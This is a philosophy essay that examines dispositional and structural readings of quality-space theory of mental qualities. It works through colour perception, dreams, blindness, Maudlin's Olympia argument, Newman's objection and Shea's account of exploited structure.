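The space changes when these abilities change. It becomes finer, for example, as a child's perception matures. Rosenthal adds that a person's ability to discriminate depends on many physical and psychological circumstances. But Young and colleagues say that what matters is how each individual performs in optimal conditions, so the woman keeps her colour qualities even when tiredness makes her worse at telling colours apart. It is harder to say which changes merely improve someone's conditions and which give her an ability she lacked. Waking her up seems only to improve her conditions, but giving her new eyes may give her a new ability.

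### Conditions, masks and surroundings

Kistler explains in *The Material Mind* that a disposition is a property we characterise by what would happen in certain conditions. A vase is fragile if it would break on falling onto a hard floor in otherwise normal circumstances, even if it sits on a shelf for ever. Kistler thinks it is a mistake to infer from this that the fragility is not fully real until the vase breaks. A French citizen over eighteen does not have the president's powers just because she could become president, but she really does have the power to stand for election.

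A fragile vase may survive a fall onto a hard floor if the floor is mounted on springs, or if the vase and the floor contain magnets that repel each other. Philosophers call such interference a mask, because it prevents a disposition from manifesting but doesn't remove it. A blindfold masks the woman's ability to sort fruit by colour. Darkness is slightly different, because it removes a condition she needs to exercise the ability.

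Some dispositions also depend on surroundings. The woman's key can open her front door only because the door has a certain lock. If a locksmith replaced the lock, the key would lose this power without changing. Whether colour discrimination is like this depends on what does the discriminating. The woman's eyes are part of her, so losing them is a change in her. But they are part of the surroundings of her visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. If the cortex does the discriminating, it could lose its power to sort colours without changing, just as the key could lose its power to open the door.

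### Whose ability it is

The ability to tell red from orange belongs most obviously to the woman, since she puts the fruit in the right bowls. But quality-space theory is about properties of her mental states, so it has to connect her ability with the state she is in while she dreams.

The dreamer probably can't use that particular state to discriminate anything. If someone woke her and showed her a tomato, the dream state would end and she would use a new visual state instead. The defender must therefore say that the dream state is red* because it is of the same type as the states she uses when she is awake.

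We then need to know what makes two states the same type. She isn't using the dream state to discriminate, so the two states must share something other than how she is using them, such as a pattern of brain activity or a position among her other possible states. The dispositional reading specifies which quality a type of state has, but we need a further rule for which states belong to the type.

I think a rule based on brain activity need not conflict with Young and colleagues. They deny that the underlying mechanisms determine which mental qualities there are, and the rule addresses a different question.

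The woman could find out which pattern of cuts opens her front door and then recognise the same pattern on a key in a drawer. Similarly, researchers could use discrimination to find out which pattern of activity is red*, and then tell from the same pattern that her dream state is red* too.

### The ability or what underlies it

Dispositions usually have a basis, meaning whatever causes their effects under the right conditions. The basis of a glass vase's fragility lies in the bonds between its molecules. According to Kistler, the philosopher David Armstrong held that the fragility is this microscopic structure, which we pick out by what it causes. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson argued in 1982 that fragility is distinct from its basis, partly because things can be fragile for different reasons. They concluded that fragility itself causes nothing, since the basis alone causes fragile things to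 break.

Both options raise a problem for mental qualities. If red* is the basis of the woman's ability, it can help explain how she sorts fruit. But someone with a differently organised brain might make the same discriminations on a different basis, and quality-space theory seems to imply that the two people have the same qualities. If red* is the ability itself, both people can have it, but on Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's view it would not explain anything they do. Young and colleagues seem to favour the basis when they call mental qualities the properties "in virtue of which" a creature can distinguish things.

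Kistler offers a solution. He thinks "dispositional" describes a way of referring to a property, and that we can also refer to the same property without mentioning what it would do. The property can belong to a whole person and have effects of its own, even if facts about her neurons explain why she has it. He applies this view to representations of colour, which psychologists posit to explain which colours people judge to be similar, much as physicists posit protons to explain what they observe in accelerators. Berger similarly takes the colours of objects to be categorical features that we pick out by how creatures discriminate them. If we apply this idea to mental qualities, red* is a property that the woman's state has now, and we identify it by its role in discrimination.

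One property can also underlie several dispositions. Kistler's example is electric charge, which disposes an object to move in an electric field, to attract objects with the opposite charge, and to veer off course when moving through a magnetic field. Charge is not identical to any of these dispositions, but it explains why they always occur together. A charged particle is still charged even if no electric field ever reaches it. Red* might likewise enable the woman to sort tomatoes, to match paint and to describe what she dreamed. If she went blind, she could no longer sort tomatoes, but it would not follow that she had lost red*.

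This explains why someone who loses a sense organ can lose the ability but keep the quality. For Kistler, the causal basis of a disposition includes everything in its possessor that helps cause the effect. The basis of the woman's ability to sort fruit therefore includes her eyes, and even the muscles in her arm, but nobody thinks that red* is in her arm. Red* can be at most the part of the basis that belongs to her visual states. That part may be undamaged even if she loses her eyes and can no longer sort the fruit.

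### Sleep, blindness and damage to the brain

There are thus three versions of the dispositional reading. A state's quality might depend on what the whole person can discriminate, on what her visual cortex can discriminate, or on a property of the state that would enable her to discriminate if the rest of her visual system were working. They make different predictions about someone who seems to see red in a dream:

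| Condition of the dreamer | Ability of the person | Ability of the cortex | Property of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy and asleep | Red* | Red* | Red* |
| Eyes destroyed, cortex intact | Not red* | Unclear which quality | Red* |
| Colour-processing areas destroyed | Not red* | Not red* | Not red* |
| Colour-processing areas intact but cut off from the eyes | Not red* | Unclear which quality | Red* |

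The healthy sleeper is the easiest case, provided that sleep only masks her ability to discriminate colours. This is more plausible than that sleep removes the ability. A critic could object that waking her changes her brain and so restores an ability she lacked while asleep, just as ice is not a liquid merely because it would flow if melted. But a gentle shake is enough to wake her, and it teaches her nothing about colours. Her success at sorting fruit a minute later depends on how her visual system was already organised.

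Now suppose an accident destroys the woman's eyes but leaves her visual cortex intact. She still dreams, and she says the tomatoes in her dreams are as red as ever. This is plausible, since some people who lose their sight have vivid hallucinations, often in colour, known as Charles Bonnet syndrome.

If the relevant ability has to be hers, her dream state is no longer red*, because she cannot tell a tomato from an orange by sight. Waking her or switching on a lamp wouldn't help. Blindness of this kind removes part of what the ability depends on, so it doesn't count as a mask.

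Her cortex, however, might still respond differently to the signals that tomatoes and oranges used to produce. Retinal implants have let blind patients read letters, which suggests that later stages of vision can keep working after someone goes blind, though reading letters does not require colour. But the cortex's ability to tell signals apart doesn't determine which colours they stand for. Suppose a surgeon connected a camera to her brain so that limes produced the signals that tomatoes used to produce. Her cortex would tell the signals apart as well as before, but the state that used to help her pick out tomatoes would now help her pick out limes. While she has neither eyes nor a camera, her present abilities don't make either the old connection or the new one correct. A defender could appeal to the connection she had before the accident, but then her present abilities alone would not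 fix the quality.

If red* is a property of the state, the dream poses no such difficulty. The same property can occur whether or not she has eyes, and it explains why she reports the same colour as before. It is less clear what justifies still calling the property red* when it no longer helps her pick out anything red.

Rosenthal could also accept the blind woman's report without conceding that her state is red*. According to Berger and Brown, higher-order-thought theory allows someone to have an experience of red when none of her visual states represents red, if she has a suitable thought that she sees red. The blind woman might therefore consciously seem to see a red tomato without being in a red* state. But one could explain a sighted person's dreams and afterimages in the same way, though Rosenthal argues that "red" in "red afterimage" describes a visual state. This answer also relies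 on his theory of consciousness, and quality-space theory is supposed to be independent of that theory.

In cerebral achromatopsia, damage to the brain has taken away a person's colour vision although her eyes still work. Her cones still respond differently to tomatoes and limes, but Berger and Brown would not count this as a difference in mental quality, because they distinguish states of the retina from mental states of the person. If she can no longer use colour to sort, match or recognise anything, she has lost the ability to discriminate colours. On the version of the reading that ties mental qualities to this ability, she has lost her colour qualities too.

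If red* is a property of her visual states, whether she can still dream in red depends on the damage. If the damage destroyed the cells whose activity had that property, she should be unable to see red or dream in it. If it only cut those cells off from her eyes, she might still dream in colour. A patient who could not tell colours apart but reported colourful dreams would therefore be evidence that qualities can remain after the ability to discriminate is lost. On Rosenthal's view this evidence would not be conclusive, because he calls sincere reports "the gold standard" for how things seem to a person but not for which mental qualities she has.

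Experimenters would also have to show the patient one colour at a time, since she might see the edge between adjacent red and green patches without having a separate quality for each.

### Abilities that are not in use

The woman looking at a tomato is not distinguishing it from a lime. Yet on the dispositional reading, her state may be red* partly because of what she would do if she saw a lime. A critic can ask why something that isn't happening should determine what her state is like now.

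Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, makes an objection of this kind to the theory that running the right computer program is enough to produce a conscious state, such as a toothache. Whether a machine is running a program depends on both the steps it goes through and what it would do with other inputs. Maudlin assumes that someone's conscious state at a time depends only on the physical activity in her at that time, and he argues that the theory conflicts with this assumption.

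To show this, he describes a machine called Olympia. For one input, a simple arm moves from left to right and carries out every step of the program. Copies of another machine stand by with their gears blocked. If the input had been different, a float would have pulled a chain, removed a block and set one of the copies going. With these copies, Olympia would respond correctly to any input, so it counts as running the program and, according to the theory, has a toothache while the arm moves.

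Now suppose that the chains rust until they would snap if pulled. Nothing pulls them on the original input, so the arm moves exactly as before. But Olympia would no longer respond correctly to other inputs, so she is no longer running the program, and the theory implies that the toothache has gone. Maudlin finds it incredible that chains that never move could make this difference.

He makes the same point about the brain. Suppose researchers record every neuron in someone's brain on two occasions and find identical activity, but between the recordings a connection that played no part in that activity was cut. If consciousness depends partly on unused abilities, the person might have been conscious during the first recording but not the second.

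If someone cuts a connection the woman would have used to respond to a lime while she is looking at her tomato, every neuron that was firing keeps firing in the same way. Yet if red* depends on everything she can discriminate, her state stops being red* at that moment. Rosenthal's local account, on which red* depends only on being able to tell a particular red from its nearest neighbours, has the same problem. Someone could instead cut a connection she would have used to respond to one of those neighbours, which she also isn't using while she looks at the tomato.

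Hardcastle, in *Conscious Computations*, replies that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the actual computations. She thinks this distinction leaves room for a computational theory of consciousness. The distinction may help someone who thinks that consciousness depends on what a machine actually does, but it is less helpful to a defender of the dispositional reading, on which unused abilities must also matter.

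The defender could say that cutting a connection changes the brain physically, so it is no surprise if the quality changes too. Maudlin answers a similar suggestion with the example of a pinball machine. Removing pins that the ball never touches changes the machine, and a ball launched in another direction might take a different path. But this ball takes the same path for the same reasons. Maudlin thinks that only what happens along the path matters to a conscious state, so the missing pins are irrelevant.

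A better reply starts from Maudlin's concession that intelligence and understanding seem more dispositional than consciousness, so it is easier to believe that they depend on what a system would do. Rosenthal holds that mental qualities can occur without consciousness, so he could group them with intelligence and understanding. But Maudlin is not satisfied with the dispositional view even for intelligence. He points out that, on this view, moving an unused piece of metal a few centimetres would mean that Olympia solved a problem stupidly rather than intelligently, though she went through the same steps.

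This is less strange if calling a state red* classifies it by its relations to other things. A key in a drawer stops being a front-door key when the locksmith replaces the lock, though the key itself stays the same. But Rosenthal also thinks we should understand how red appears to someone in terms of perceptual role. If cutting the unused connection changes how the tomato looks to the woman, she can't say so at the time, because the neurons that control her speech are firing exactly as before. If it doesn't change how the tomato looks, the appearance of red doesn't depend on the full range of her abilities.

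The objection does not arise if red* is a property of her present state and we use its role only to identify that property. Cutting an unused connection would then leave the property unchanged. Causal connections could still matter, however. Maudlin discusses a story by Arnold Zuboff in which someone scatters a brain's neurons across the universe and attaches a device to each one that makes it fire at the right time without any input from the others. Maudlin agrees with defenders of computational theories that the scattered neurons lack the brain's original pattern of activity. Red* could therefore depend on how the active parts of her brain affect one another now, but not on connections she isn't using.

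### Losing blue and green

The same difficulty arises when abilities change gradually. Suppose the woman loses the ability to tell apart blue, green and all the shades between them. She can still tell reds apart as well as ever. As when her lenses yellowed, red* therefore survives on Rosenthal's local account but not on a fully holistic one.

Berger calls his view "quasi-holistic". He says that a creature cannot see any colour unless it can see a sufficient number of others. That would allow red* to survive the loss of a few distant colours, though it is hard to see how to decide how many are enough. But he also says that the nature of each colour involves all the others that creatures are disposed to discriminate from it. If this is also true of mental qualities, and we apply it to one person at a time, any loss or gain would change red*. Learning to distinguish two new greens, for example,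 would change how that person sees tomatoes.

The local account avoids this result, but it doesn't keep everything about red* the same. Suppose her most vivid hues form a circle in the order red, yellow, green and blue, with 30 JNDs between each colour and the next. Green is then 60 JNDs from red in either direction. When she loses the 30 JNDs between green and blue, the route from red to green through blue shortens to 30. On Rosenthal's measure of similarity, if we count JNDs by the shortest route, her quality for red things is now as similar to her quality for green things as it is to yellow*.

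Rosenthal could accept this and say that red* is still the same quality. But he also says that each mental quality has a unique location in the space, which individuates it. If red* can stay the same while its distance from green* halves, its location must depend only on its immediate surroundings. An experimenter could at least test the measure by asking someone with this kind of loss whether red now looks as much like green as like yellow.

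Changes close to red are a problem for the local account too. Suppose we number a row of reds from 1 to 100, and the woman can just tell apart any two whose numbers differ by 2. The nearest reds she can tell from 50 are 48 and 52. As she gets older, she needs a difference of 4, so the nearest are 46 and 54. If red 50 produces the quality that enables her to distinguish it from the nearest reds she can tell it from, then it now produces a different quality, because those reds have changed. Rosenthal could say that the quality is the same but has become less precise, but he would then need to identify it without relying on exactly which reds she can tell it from.

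A further problem arises when someone can discriminate very few colours. Suppose the woman loses one colour after another until she can only tell red from green. Berger and Brown point out that some rival theories allow a creature to see just one colour, because they explain each perceptual state by its connection to the property it represents. Quality-space theory rules this out, but it should allow two colours, since she can still tell them apart. Yet the only relation left in her space is the difference between the two colours, which is symmetrical. Rosenthal says that a symmetrical space would in effect fold over on itself, making the qualities on either side the same. But she needs two qualities to tell the two colours apart. To say which is red* and which is green*, we have to mention the tomatoes and limes that produce them.

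## Whether a matching structure is enough

Once the woman can tell only red from green, we have to mention tomatoes and limes to say which of her two qualities is red*. On the structural reading, we should never need to mention such objects, because a state has a mental quality if its relations to other states match the relations among perceptible properties, whatever causes it and whatever the system does with it. The reading easily accounts for dreams, blindness and injuries that cut her visual states off from her eyes, because the states can keep their relations to one another in all these cases.

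Taken literally, though, the reading implies that far too many things have mental qualities. A ripening tomato turns from green to yellow, then orange, then red. The relations among these states match the relations among the perceptible colours perfectly, because the states are those colours. A ripe tomato would therefore be in a red* state, but nobody thinks that tomatoes have mental qualities.

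A defender can restrict the reading to mental states, so that structure determines only which quality a mental state has. The defender then needs a separate account of what makes a state mental.

### What structuralists claim

Many researchers now describe experience with mathematical spaces, but doing so does not commit them to the structural reading. *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science* (Kleiner, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of work. Structural research uses spaces to describe experiences without making claims about what experiences are. Structuralist research adds the claim that each experience or quality has a unique location in its space, so that someone who knew all the relations would know which experience was which.

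The philosophers Sascha Benjamin Fink, Lukas Kob and Holger Lyre are structuralists in this sense. Kleiner quotes their 2021 claim that specifying what something is involves nothing "over and above stating its location in a structure". They also hold that the brain activity responsible for experiences must preserve the relations among those experiences. A researcher who knew how people's colour experiences were related could then search the brain for states related in the same way. The neuroscientist Naotsugu Tsuchiya and his colleagues likewise characterise an experience by its relations to all other experiences. They draw on the Yoneda lemma, a theorem of category theory which implies that an object's relations to all other objects determine it up to isomorphism.

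These claims are about which experience someone has and which brain states go with it. They do not imply that everything with the right structure has experiences. Fink, Kob and Lyre mean a structure that relates experiences to one another, so a ripening tomato does not have it.

Fleming and Shea (2024), in *Quality space computations for consciousness*, point out that the method doesn't require structuralism. A detective can identify a burglar by his fingerprints even though they don't make him who he is. Similarities among colours could likewise help researchers find the brain states behind colour experience, even if those similarities weren't essential to the experiences. In their example, researchers can work out which colour a person is seeing from activity in either V1, the first visual area of the cortex, or V4, a later area. But colours that look alike produce similar activity only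 in V4, which suggests that V4 and not V1 is part of the basis of colour experience.

Kleiner doubts that experiences and brain states must have matching structures. He compares the code of a computer game with the scene on the screen. The code determines every feature of the scene, but nothing in it is arranged like the scene. Similarly, brain activity might determine the relations among colour experiences without having those relations itself. If so, a match would not be necessary for experience, let alone enough. The V4 result is some evidence of a match for colour, but it doesn't show that there must be one.

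Lyre also disagrees with Rosenthal about where the structure comes from. He argues that JNDs yield only "pairwise discriminations", which cannot order our experiences, so we also need people's judgements of similarity. Rosenthal replies that for something to appear red is for it to appear as it does when one sees a red thing, so an ordering of the stimuli also orders the appearances. A network of JNDs does provide more than separate pairs, since one can count the steps between distant colours. But Lyre could fairly ask why that count should match how similar the colours look.

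### Newman's objection

In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that we know only the structure of the physical world. The mathematician Max Newman replied a year later that in that case we know almost nothing about the world except how many things it contains, because any collection of things can have any structure if there are enough of them.

A fork, a spoon, a cup and a plate can be given the same structure as four greys in a row from black to white. We pair the fork with black, the spoon with dark grey, the cup with light grey and the plate with white. We then define a relation that holds between the fork and the spoon, between the spoon and the cup, between the cup and the plate, and between no other two. This counts as a relation because in mathematics a relation is just a set of pairs, so the four objects now have the same structure as the greys. We could also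 have put them in any of 12 different rows, or in a ring.

The trick always works. Let *f* be a one-to-one map from a set of colours to some other set, and let *R* be any relation among the colours. We can define a relation *S* on the other set by the rule

*S*(*f*(*x*), *f*(*y*)) if and only if *R*(*x*, *y*),

and *f* then preserves the structure by definition. Kleiner makes the same point about experiences and brains. If only one of them comes with a structure, then saying that a map between them preserves structure amounts to saying nothing.

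The problem affects qualities too. Kleiner and Ludwig consider topologies, which record, roughly, which points of a space belong together. Any set of qualities satisfies the axioms for a topology that separates every quality from the rest, and for one that divides the qualities into two groups, wherever we choose to divide them. We learn nothing about colour experience from either result, because the same results hold for sets of any other objects.

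The usual reply is that only real relations count. Suppose the fork weighs 40 grams, the spoon 50, the cup 300 and the plate 450. Their order by weight doesn't depend on how anyone lists them, so we can't choose to put the plate between the fork and the spoon. This rules out all but one of the 12 rows. But four objects in order of weight have the same structure as four greys in order of lightness. So if a matching structure of real relations were enough, the four objects would still have the qualities of the greys.

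A defender of the view that a matching structure is enough can say that accidental matches become unlikely as structures get larger. A random ordering of four objects has a 1 in 12 chance of matching a given row if either end can come first. With ten objects, the chance is 1 in 1,814,400. A three-dimensional space of several million colours would match almost nothing by chance.

But not all matches are accidental. A paint company could print a chart with a patch for every colour people can discriminate, and place similar colours close together. The distances on the paper would be real relations, and they would match the relations among the colours by design, but the chart would still have no mental qualities. So a match must involve real relations to mean anything, but real relations are not enough.

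Kleiner and Ludwig's requirement that something in experience correspond to the structure works well for choosing among the many structures we might ascribe to a person's experiences. But we can't use it to determine whether a thing has experiences, since we have to know that before we can apply it.

### Inversion and symmetry

Even if only real relations among mental states count, they might not settle which quality is which. Kleiner gives an exact condition in terms of automorphisms, which are one-to-one maps of a structure onto itself that preserve its relations. The map that moves no points is always an automorphism. If there is any other, at least two points have the same place in the structure, and structuralism about those points is false.

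The row of greys has another automorphism if the only relation is being neighbours. If we exchange black with white, and dark grey with light grey, any two greys that were neighbours still are. The circle of most vivid hues in the earlier example has many more. It has 120 steps, with 30 JNDs from red to yellow, yellow to green, green to blue, and blue back to red. We can rotate it to any of 120 positions, with or without flipping it first, so it has 240 automorphisms. One of them exchanges red with green and leaves yellow and blue in place.

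Philosophers have long worried that two people might sort and name colours identically even though one has the quality on seeing tomatoes that the other has on seeing limes, and vice versa. If the space of qualities were as regular as a circle, its structure could not rule this out.

Defenders of quality-space theory reply that real quality spaces are irregular. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Inverted Qualia*, the philosopher Bernard Harrison first raised this kind of difficulty for undetectable inversion in 1967. Suppose the woman can distinguish 40 steps between red and blue, but only 30 between green and blue. If the man's red* and green* were exchanged while his blue* stayed the same, he would have only 30 steps between the qualities that red and blue things produce in him. He would be unable to distinguish some purples that she can, and an experimenter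 could detect this.

"Could" here means only that what the man was disposed to do would differ in some way. The Encyclopedia points out that this difference might be extremely subtle, so we might never know whether anyone was inverted. That matters little for the structural reading, on which a difference in the pattern counts even if nobody detects it.

CIELAB, a standard colour space that Kleiner calls the closest approximation we have to a space of colour experiences, is very uneven. He adds that any remaining symmetries might disappear if we also counted how pleasant or unpleasant colours are. Young and colleagues go further and say that the quality space of every known sense is asymmetric. This is a strong claim, since they also say that nobody has built such a space for smell.

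Their argument about greys is weaker still. They say that even the row of greys is asymmetrical because of an effect called anchoring, in which the lightest shade in any group of surfaces tends to look pure white. But anchoring concerns how a shade looks alongside others, whereas Young and colleagues build their spaces from JNDs. Anchoring would make the row asymmetrical only if we added another kind of relation.

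Rosenthal also replies that a symmetrical space would fold over on itself. This reply fails for the four greys, as it did for red and green, because it would leave the woman with two qualities for four cards that she can tell apart. Two things can share a place in the pattern and still be distinct. An unmarked stick has two ends, though no description of the stick alone distinguishes one from the other.

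The reply works better for comparisons between people. Suppose that the man's row of greys is the reverse of the woman's. If the rows are symmetrical, and structure is all there is to a quality, then there is no fact about whether his black* is her black* or her white*, and so there is no hidden inversion. Anyone who thinks there is still such a fact has already rejected the structural reading.

Clark defines colour qualities without reference to stimuli, so symmetry would cause him more trouble than it causes Rosenthal. If the hues formed a perfectly regular circle, any description he gave of how orange relates to the other hues would also fit some other hue. Clark discusses such cases in his chapter *Qualitative Character and Conceivable Inversions* (2022), which Rosenthal recommends.

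Asymmetry rules out shuffling the qualities, because that would disturb the pattern, but it still allows all of them to be replaced at once by a different set with the same asymmetric pattern. Someone who believes that each quality has an intrinsic nature will say that the man could have such a set. Structuralists deny that the two sets would differ, and Kleiner notes that on their view there are no intrinsic or private qualities. Neither side has a clear example from colour, but the senses may provide one.

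### Two senses with the same shape

Loudness runs from faint to deafening, and brightness runs from dim to dazzling. Suppose the woman can distinguish 100 steps of each, and the steps are related in the same way. Step 40 of loudness then has the same place on its scale as step 40 of brightness. If structure were enough, these two steps would be the same quality, and hearing a moderately loud hum would be just like seeing a moderately bright lamp.

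One reply is that neither row exists on its own, since brightness belongs to a space with hue and saturation, loudness belongs to one with pitch and timbre, and these larger spaces probably differ in shape. But that is a fact about humans, and another creature could have one sense that responded only to brightness and another that responded only to loudness. Young and colleagues also describe warmth and cold as forming a one-dimensional space, as greys do. If these two rows had the same number of steps, it would be strange to conclude that feeling cold is a way of seeing black.

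Rosenthal's better reply is to separate the senses before comparing their spaces. Two stimuli that are just noticeably different would be indistinguishable if they were physically any closer, but making a hum quieter or lower doesn't make it harder to tell from a lamp. So no stimulus of one sense is just noticeably different from a stimulus of another, and each sense has its own space.

Young and colleagues turn this into a test. Two stimuli belong to the same sense if we can make them indistinguishable by changing them little by little. The test handles cases that are difficult for other ways of counting the senses. Capsaicin, the compound that makes chillies hot, activates the same receptor as high temperatures, so counting senses by their receptors would group the two together. But nobody can turn capsaicin into heat by small steps, so on this test they belong to different senses.

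The test has trouble with mixtures. Vanillin has only a smell, and sugar has only a taste. An experimenter could give the woman a mouthful of pure vanillin, then a series of mouthfuls with slightly more sugar and less vanillin each time, ending with pure sugar. If she could not tell any mouthful from the next, the test would count smell and taste as one sense. Young and colleagues accept that they need a rule about which stimuli an experimenter may mix and hope to base it on perceptual role.

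They seem wrong to think that light and sound need no such rule. Suppose a box emits a hum and no light. The experimenter turns the hum down a little and a lamp in the box up a little, over and over, until the box is silent and glowing. If the steps are small enough, the woman can't tell any stage from the next. Unless a rule forbids such boxes, sight and hearing count as one sense too.

Even if we find a satisfactory rule, the criterion is about stimuli, so it does not help the structural reading. Whether two stimuli would be indistinguishable if they were physically closer depends on facts about hums and lamps, which no list of relations among the woman's states includes.

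A defender might add the result of the test to the structure, but from this we would learn only that she has two senses, and we would still have to mention sounds to say which one is loudness. Her states fall into two rows, and no chain of JNDs leads from one to the other. If we exchange each step of loudness with the same step of brightness, every relation stays the same, including the gap between the rows. This exchange is an automorphism, so the problem of symmetry arises again, this time between whole rows.

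People can compare qualities across senses, and a defender could use these comparisons to link the rows. Fleming and Shea mention that people can judge which shapes go with which sounds. But if someone matches loud hums with bright lamps, the matches link each step in one row to its counterpart in the other, and exchanging the rows preserves these links. The links would distinguish the rows only if they were asymmetric.

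Mentioning the perceptible property isn't always enough either. The woman can both see and feel how big an orange is. Size is a single property, but Rosenthal holds that sight and touch each have their own mental qualities for it. He thinks that we see sizes through boundaries between colours and feel them through differences in pressure, and that infants have to learn which seen size goes with which felt size. If the two spaces of size had the same structure, they would also correspond to the same properties, so we could distinguish their qualities only by saying how she detected the size.

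### Structure that nothing uses

The paint chart has a real, asymmetrical and very large structure, and we can say which patch corresponds to which colour, but it has no mental qualities. One thing it lacks is any internal process that uses the distances between its patches, although a decorator may use them.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that a match between a system's inner states and the world is easy to find, for much the reason Newman gave, and that it matters for representation only if the system uses it. Roughly, the system's own processing must be sensitive to the relation among the inner states, and that relation must correspond to a relation in the world that matters for what the system does. The correspondence must also help to explain how the system succeeds.

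One of his examples is a rat in a maze. Place cells in its hippocampus each become active when the rat is in a certain place. Cells for nearby places also tend to activate one another, so a rat that pauses at a junction can activate a series of them before it moves, and can pick the shorter route. The rat exploits this activation relation, because the relation guides its choice and corresponds to closeness in the maze. Even if the cells' positions in the rat's head happened to form a perfect map of the maze, it would make no difference, because nothing in the rat responds to how far apart two cells are.

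Shea's requirement also answers a question that the appeal to real relations left open. Suppose that four grey cards affect just two cells in the woman's visual system, each of which is either off (0) or on (1), and that some later cell adds the first to twice the second:

| Card | First cell | Second cell | Later cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Dark grey | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Light grey | 0 | 1 | 2 |
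| White | 1 | 1 | 3 |

If we treat the activity of the two cells as coordinates, the cards lie at the corners of a square. Black is at a distance of 1 from both dark grey and light grey, and √2 from white, so the four shades form a ring. If we use the later cell's activity instead, they form an evenly spaced row. Both structures are physically present in her head. If her responses depend on the later cell, her visual system uses the row and not the ring. If the later cell had added the second cell's activity to twice the first's, dark grey and light grey would have swapped places in the row.

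The same holds for the evidence about V1 and V4. If researchers can tell from activity in V1 which colour a person is seeing, they could also invent a measure of distance between patterns of activity there that places similar colours close together. Anyone who claims that V4 has the structure of colour and V1 does not is therefore claiming that one measure of distance is the right one. The best reason to prefer that measure would be that later parts of the brain respond to the distances it gives.

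Exploiting similarities takes more than telling colours apart, since arbitrary codes for red and orange would be enough for sorting fruit. Suppose the woman has learned that red tomatoes are ripe. She exploits the similarity between her states for red and orange if she then expects an orange tomato to be riper than a green one. She also exploits it if she looks for the closest colour when a shop has run out of her paint. Both behaviours would go wrong if her states didn't resemble one another in the right pattern, so they are better evidence than sorting is that red* is more like orange* than like green*.

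Shea's theory is about what states represent, so a defender of mental qualities has to apply it carefully, because a state could represent red without having a mental quality. On Rosenthal's view, the thought that tomatoes are red is such a state. Shea's theory also doesn't require a system to exploit a structure at every moment. On his account, a system's functions come from its history, such as evolution and learning, so a rat asleep in its cage still has a map of the maze. The woman's dream states can likewise belong to a structure that she exploits when awake.

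### Which parts of the brain would have to use it

A state belongs to many systems at once, so we can also ask which system must be sensitive to the similarities. Fleming and Shea ask this about conscious experience, beginning with two views of what the similarities contribute.

On the more modest view, a person experiences only the relations between the qualities she has at the time. Fleming and Shea compare this to a thermometer. The mercury stands at one of many possible levels, but a single reading doesn't show how that level is related to the others. The woman who looks at a tomato beside a lime experiences the difference between red and green, but not the difference between red and blue.

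On the bolder view, the whole space affects how each quality appears. A quality is like the blue dot on a phone's map, which shows where someone is in relation to everything else on the screen. If a distant part of the map were missing, the dot would show less, even though it had not moved. A creature that could only ever see a single flash of light would not see it as having any colour. The woman who sees a red flash in the dark does see it as coloured, because she has the rest of the space.

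The bolder view is open to Maudlin's objection that parts of a machine that play no role in its activity can't affect what it experiences. Fleming and Shea reply that the wider network in the brain is actual, even if the other experiences are only possible. But Maudlin's rusty chains were also actual, so the reply helps only if the network is doing something while the woman looks at the tomato, such as sending signals between neighbouring cells.

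Fleming and Shea then consider three families of theories about what makes a state conscious:

- On localist theories, activity in the sensory areas is enough. The similarities among its patterns are already part of experience, and no other system has to use them.
- On full-content theories, another system must represent the sensory content again. Fleming and Shea put Rosenthal's higher-order-thought theory here, along with Stanislas Dehaene's theory that a state becomes conscious when a central "workspace" broadcasts a copy of it across the brain. Similarities that the copy leaves out are not experienced.
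- On lean theories, another system only has to let the sensory state through, as a guard opens a gate, or share it widely. It need not copy the similarities.

All three can accept the modest view. The bolder view is harder for full-content theories to accept, because the second system would have to represent the whole space every time a person saw one colour.

The existing evidence is mixed. When people keep looking at a picture, overall activity in their visual areas soon drops, but the similarities among the patterns for different pictures stay the same. This fits localist and lean theories. In the prefrontal cortex, where full-content theories tend to locate the copy, the pattern is briefer, and differences between stimuli grow or shrink depending on whether they matter for the task. If experience followed the prefrontal pattern, colours should look more alike when they don't matter for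 the task. Fleming and Shea leave open whether they do, since tasks and attention affect people's judgements of similarity.

One finding suggests that a structured state in a sensory area is not enough for experience. When experimenters show a different face to each eye, a viewer sees only one at a time. In monkeys, researchers could work out both faces from cells in the inferotemporal cortex, including the one the monkey was not seeing, though the cells coded the two along different dimensions. On Rosenthal's theory, the unseen face could also produce mental qualities, so the finding counts against structure as an account of consciousness but not as an account of mental qualities.

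Fleming and Shea propose several experiments. To test the modest view, researchers could stop the neurons that code one dimension of a space from firing. Qualities that don't depend on that dimension should look the same as before. To test the bolder view, they could change the connections that give the space its shape, then use optogenetics, which activates cells with light, to recreate exactly the same pattern of active cells as before. If the whole space matters, the experience should differ even though the pattern is the same.

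Testing the effect of removing a piece requires the rest of the pattern to stay the same, but any damage might change it. Fleming and Shea compare a paper map with a stretched rubber one. Cutting a piece out of the paper map leaves the rest in place, so if the dot then means something different, the missing piece is the reason. Cutting a piece out of the rubber map moves everything else, which could also change what the dot means. They cite an experiment in which Song and colleagues used training to strengthen the connections between two points in the visual field, after which the distance between other, untrained points looked different too. This is suggestive, but the training may have changed the rest of the pattern as well.

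Even in the ideal experiment, if the researchers restored the same activity everywhere in the brain, including the parts that control speech, a person would say just what she had said before, whether or not the tomato looked different. The experiment can therefore support the bolder view only if the altered connections make some difference to later activity. But then a defender of the modest view can say that the difference in activity, and not the shape of the space, changed the experience.

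Full-content theories are harder to test, because researchers would have to interfere with the sensory areas and the prefrontal cortex at once. Fleming and Shea suggest starting with magnetic stimulation of the prefrontal cortex, or with patients who have damage there, to see whether people's judgements of similarity change. If the judgements did change, researchers would still have to find out whether the colours looked different or people had become worse at comparing them. Most of the precise techniques can be used only in animals, whose experiences are difficult to study, so a first step would be to combine these techniques with behavioural tests of which stimuli an animal treats as similar.

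### What has to be added

The structural reading becomes much more plausible with three additions. A state has a given mental quality if:

- it is a perceptual state of a creature, and its relations to the creature's other perceptual states match the relations among the properties that one of its senses detects or used to detect;
- the creature's perceptual system exploits those relations, or did so in the past; and
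- enough of the states have, or once had, a regular connection with particular perceptible properties, through that sense, to settle which position is which.

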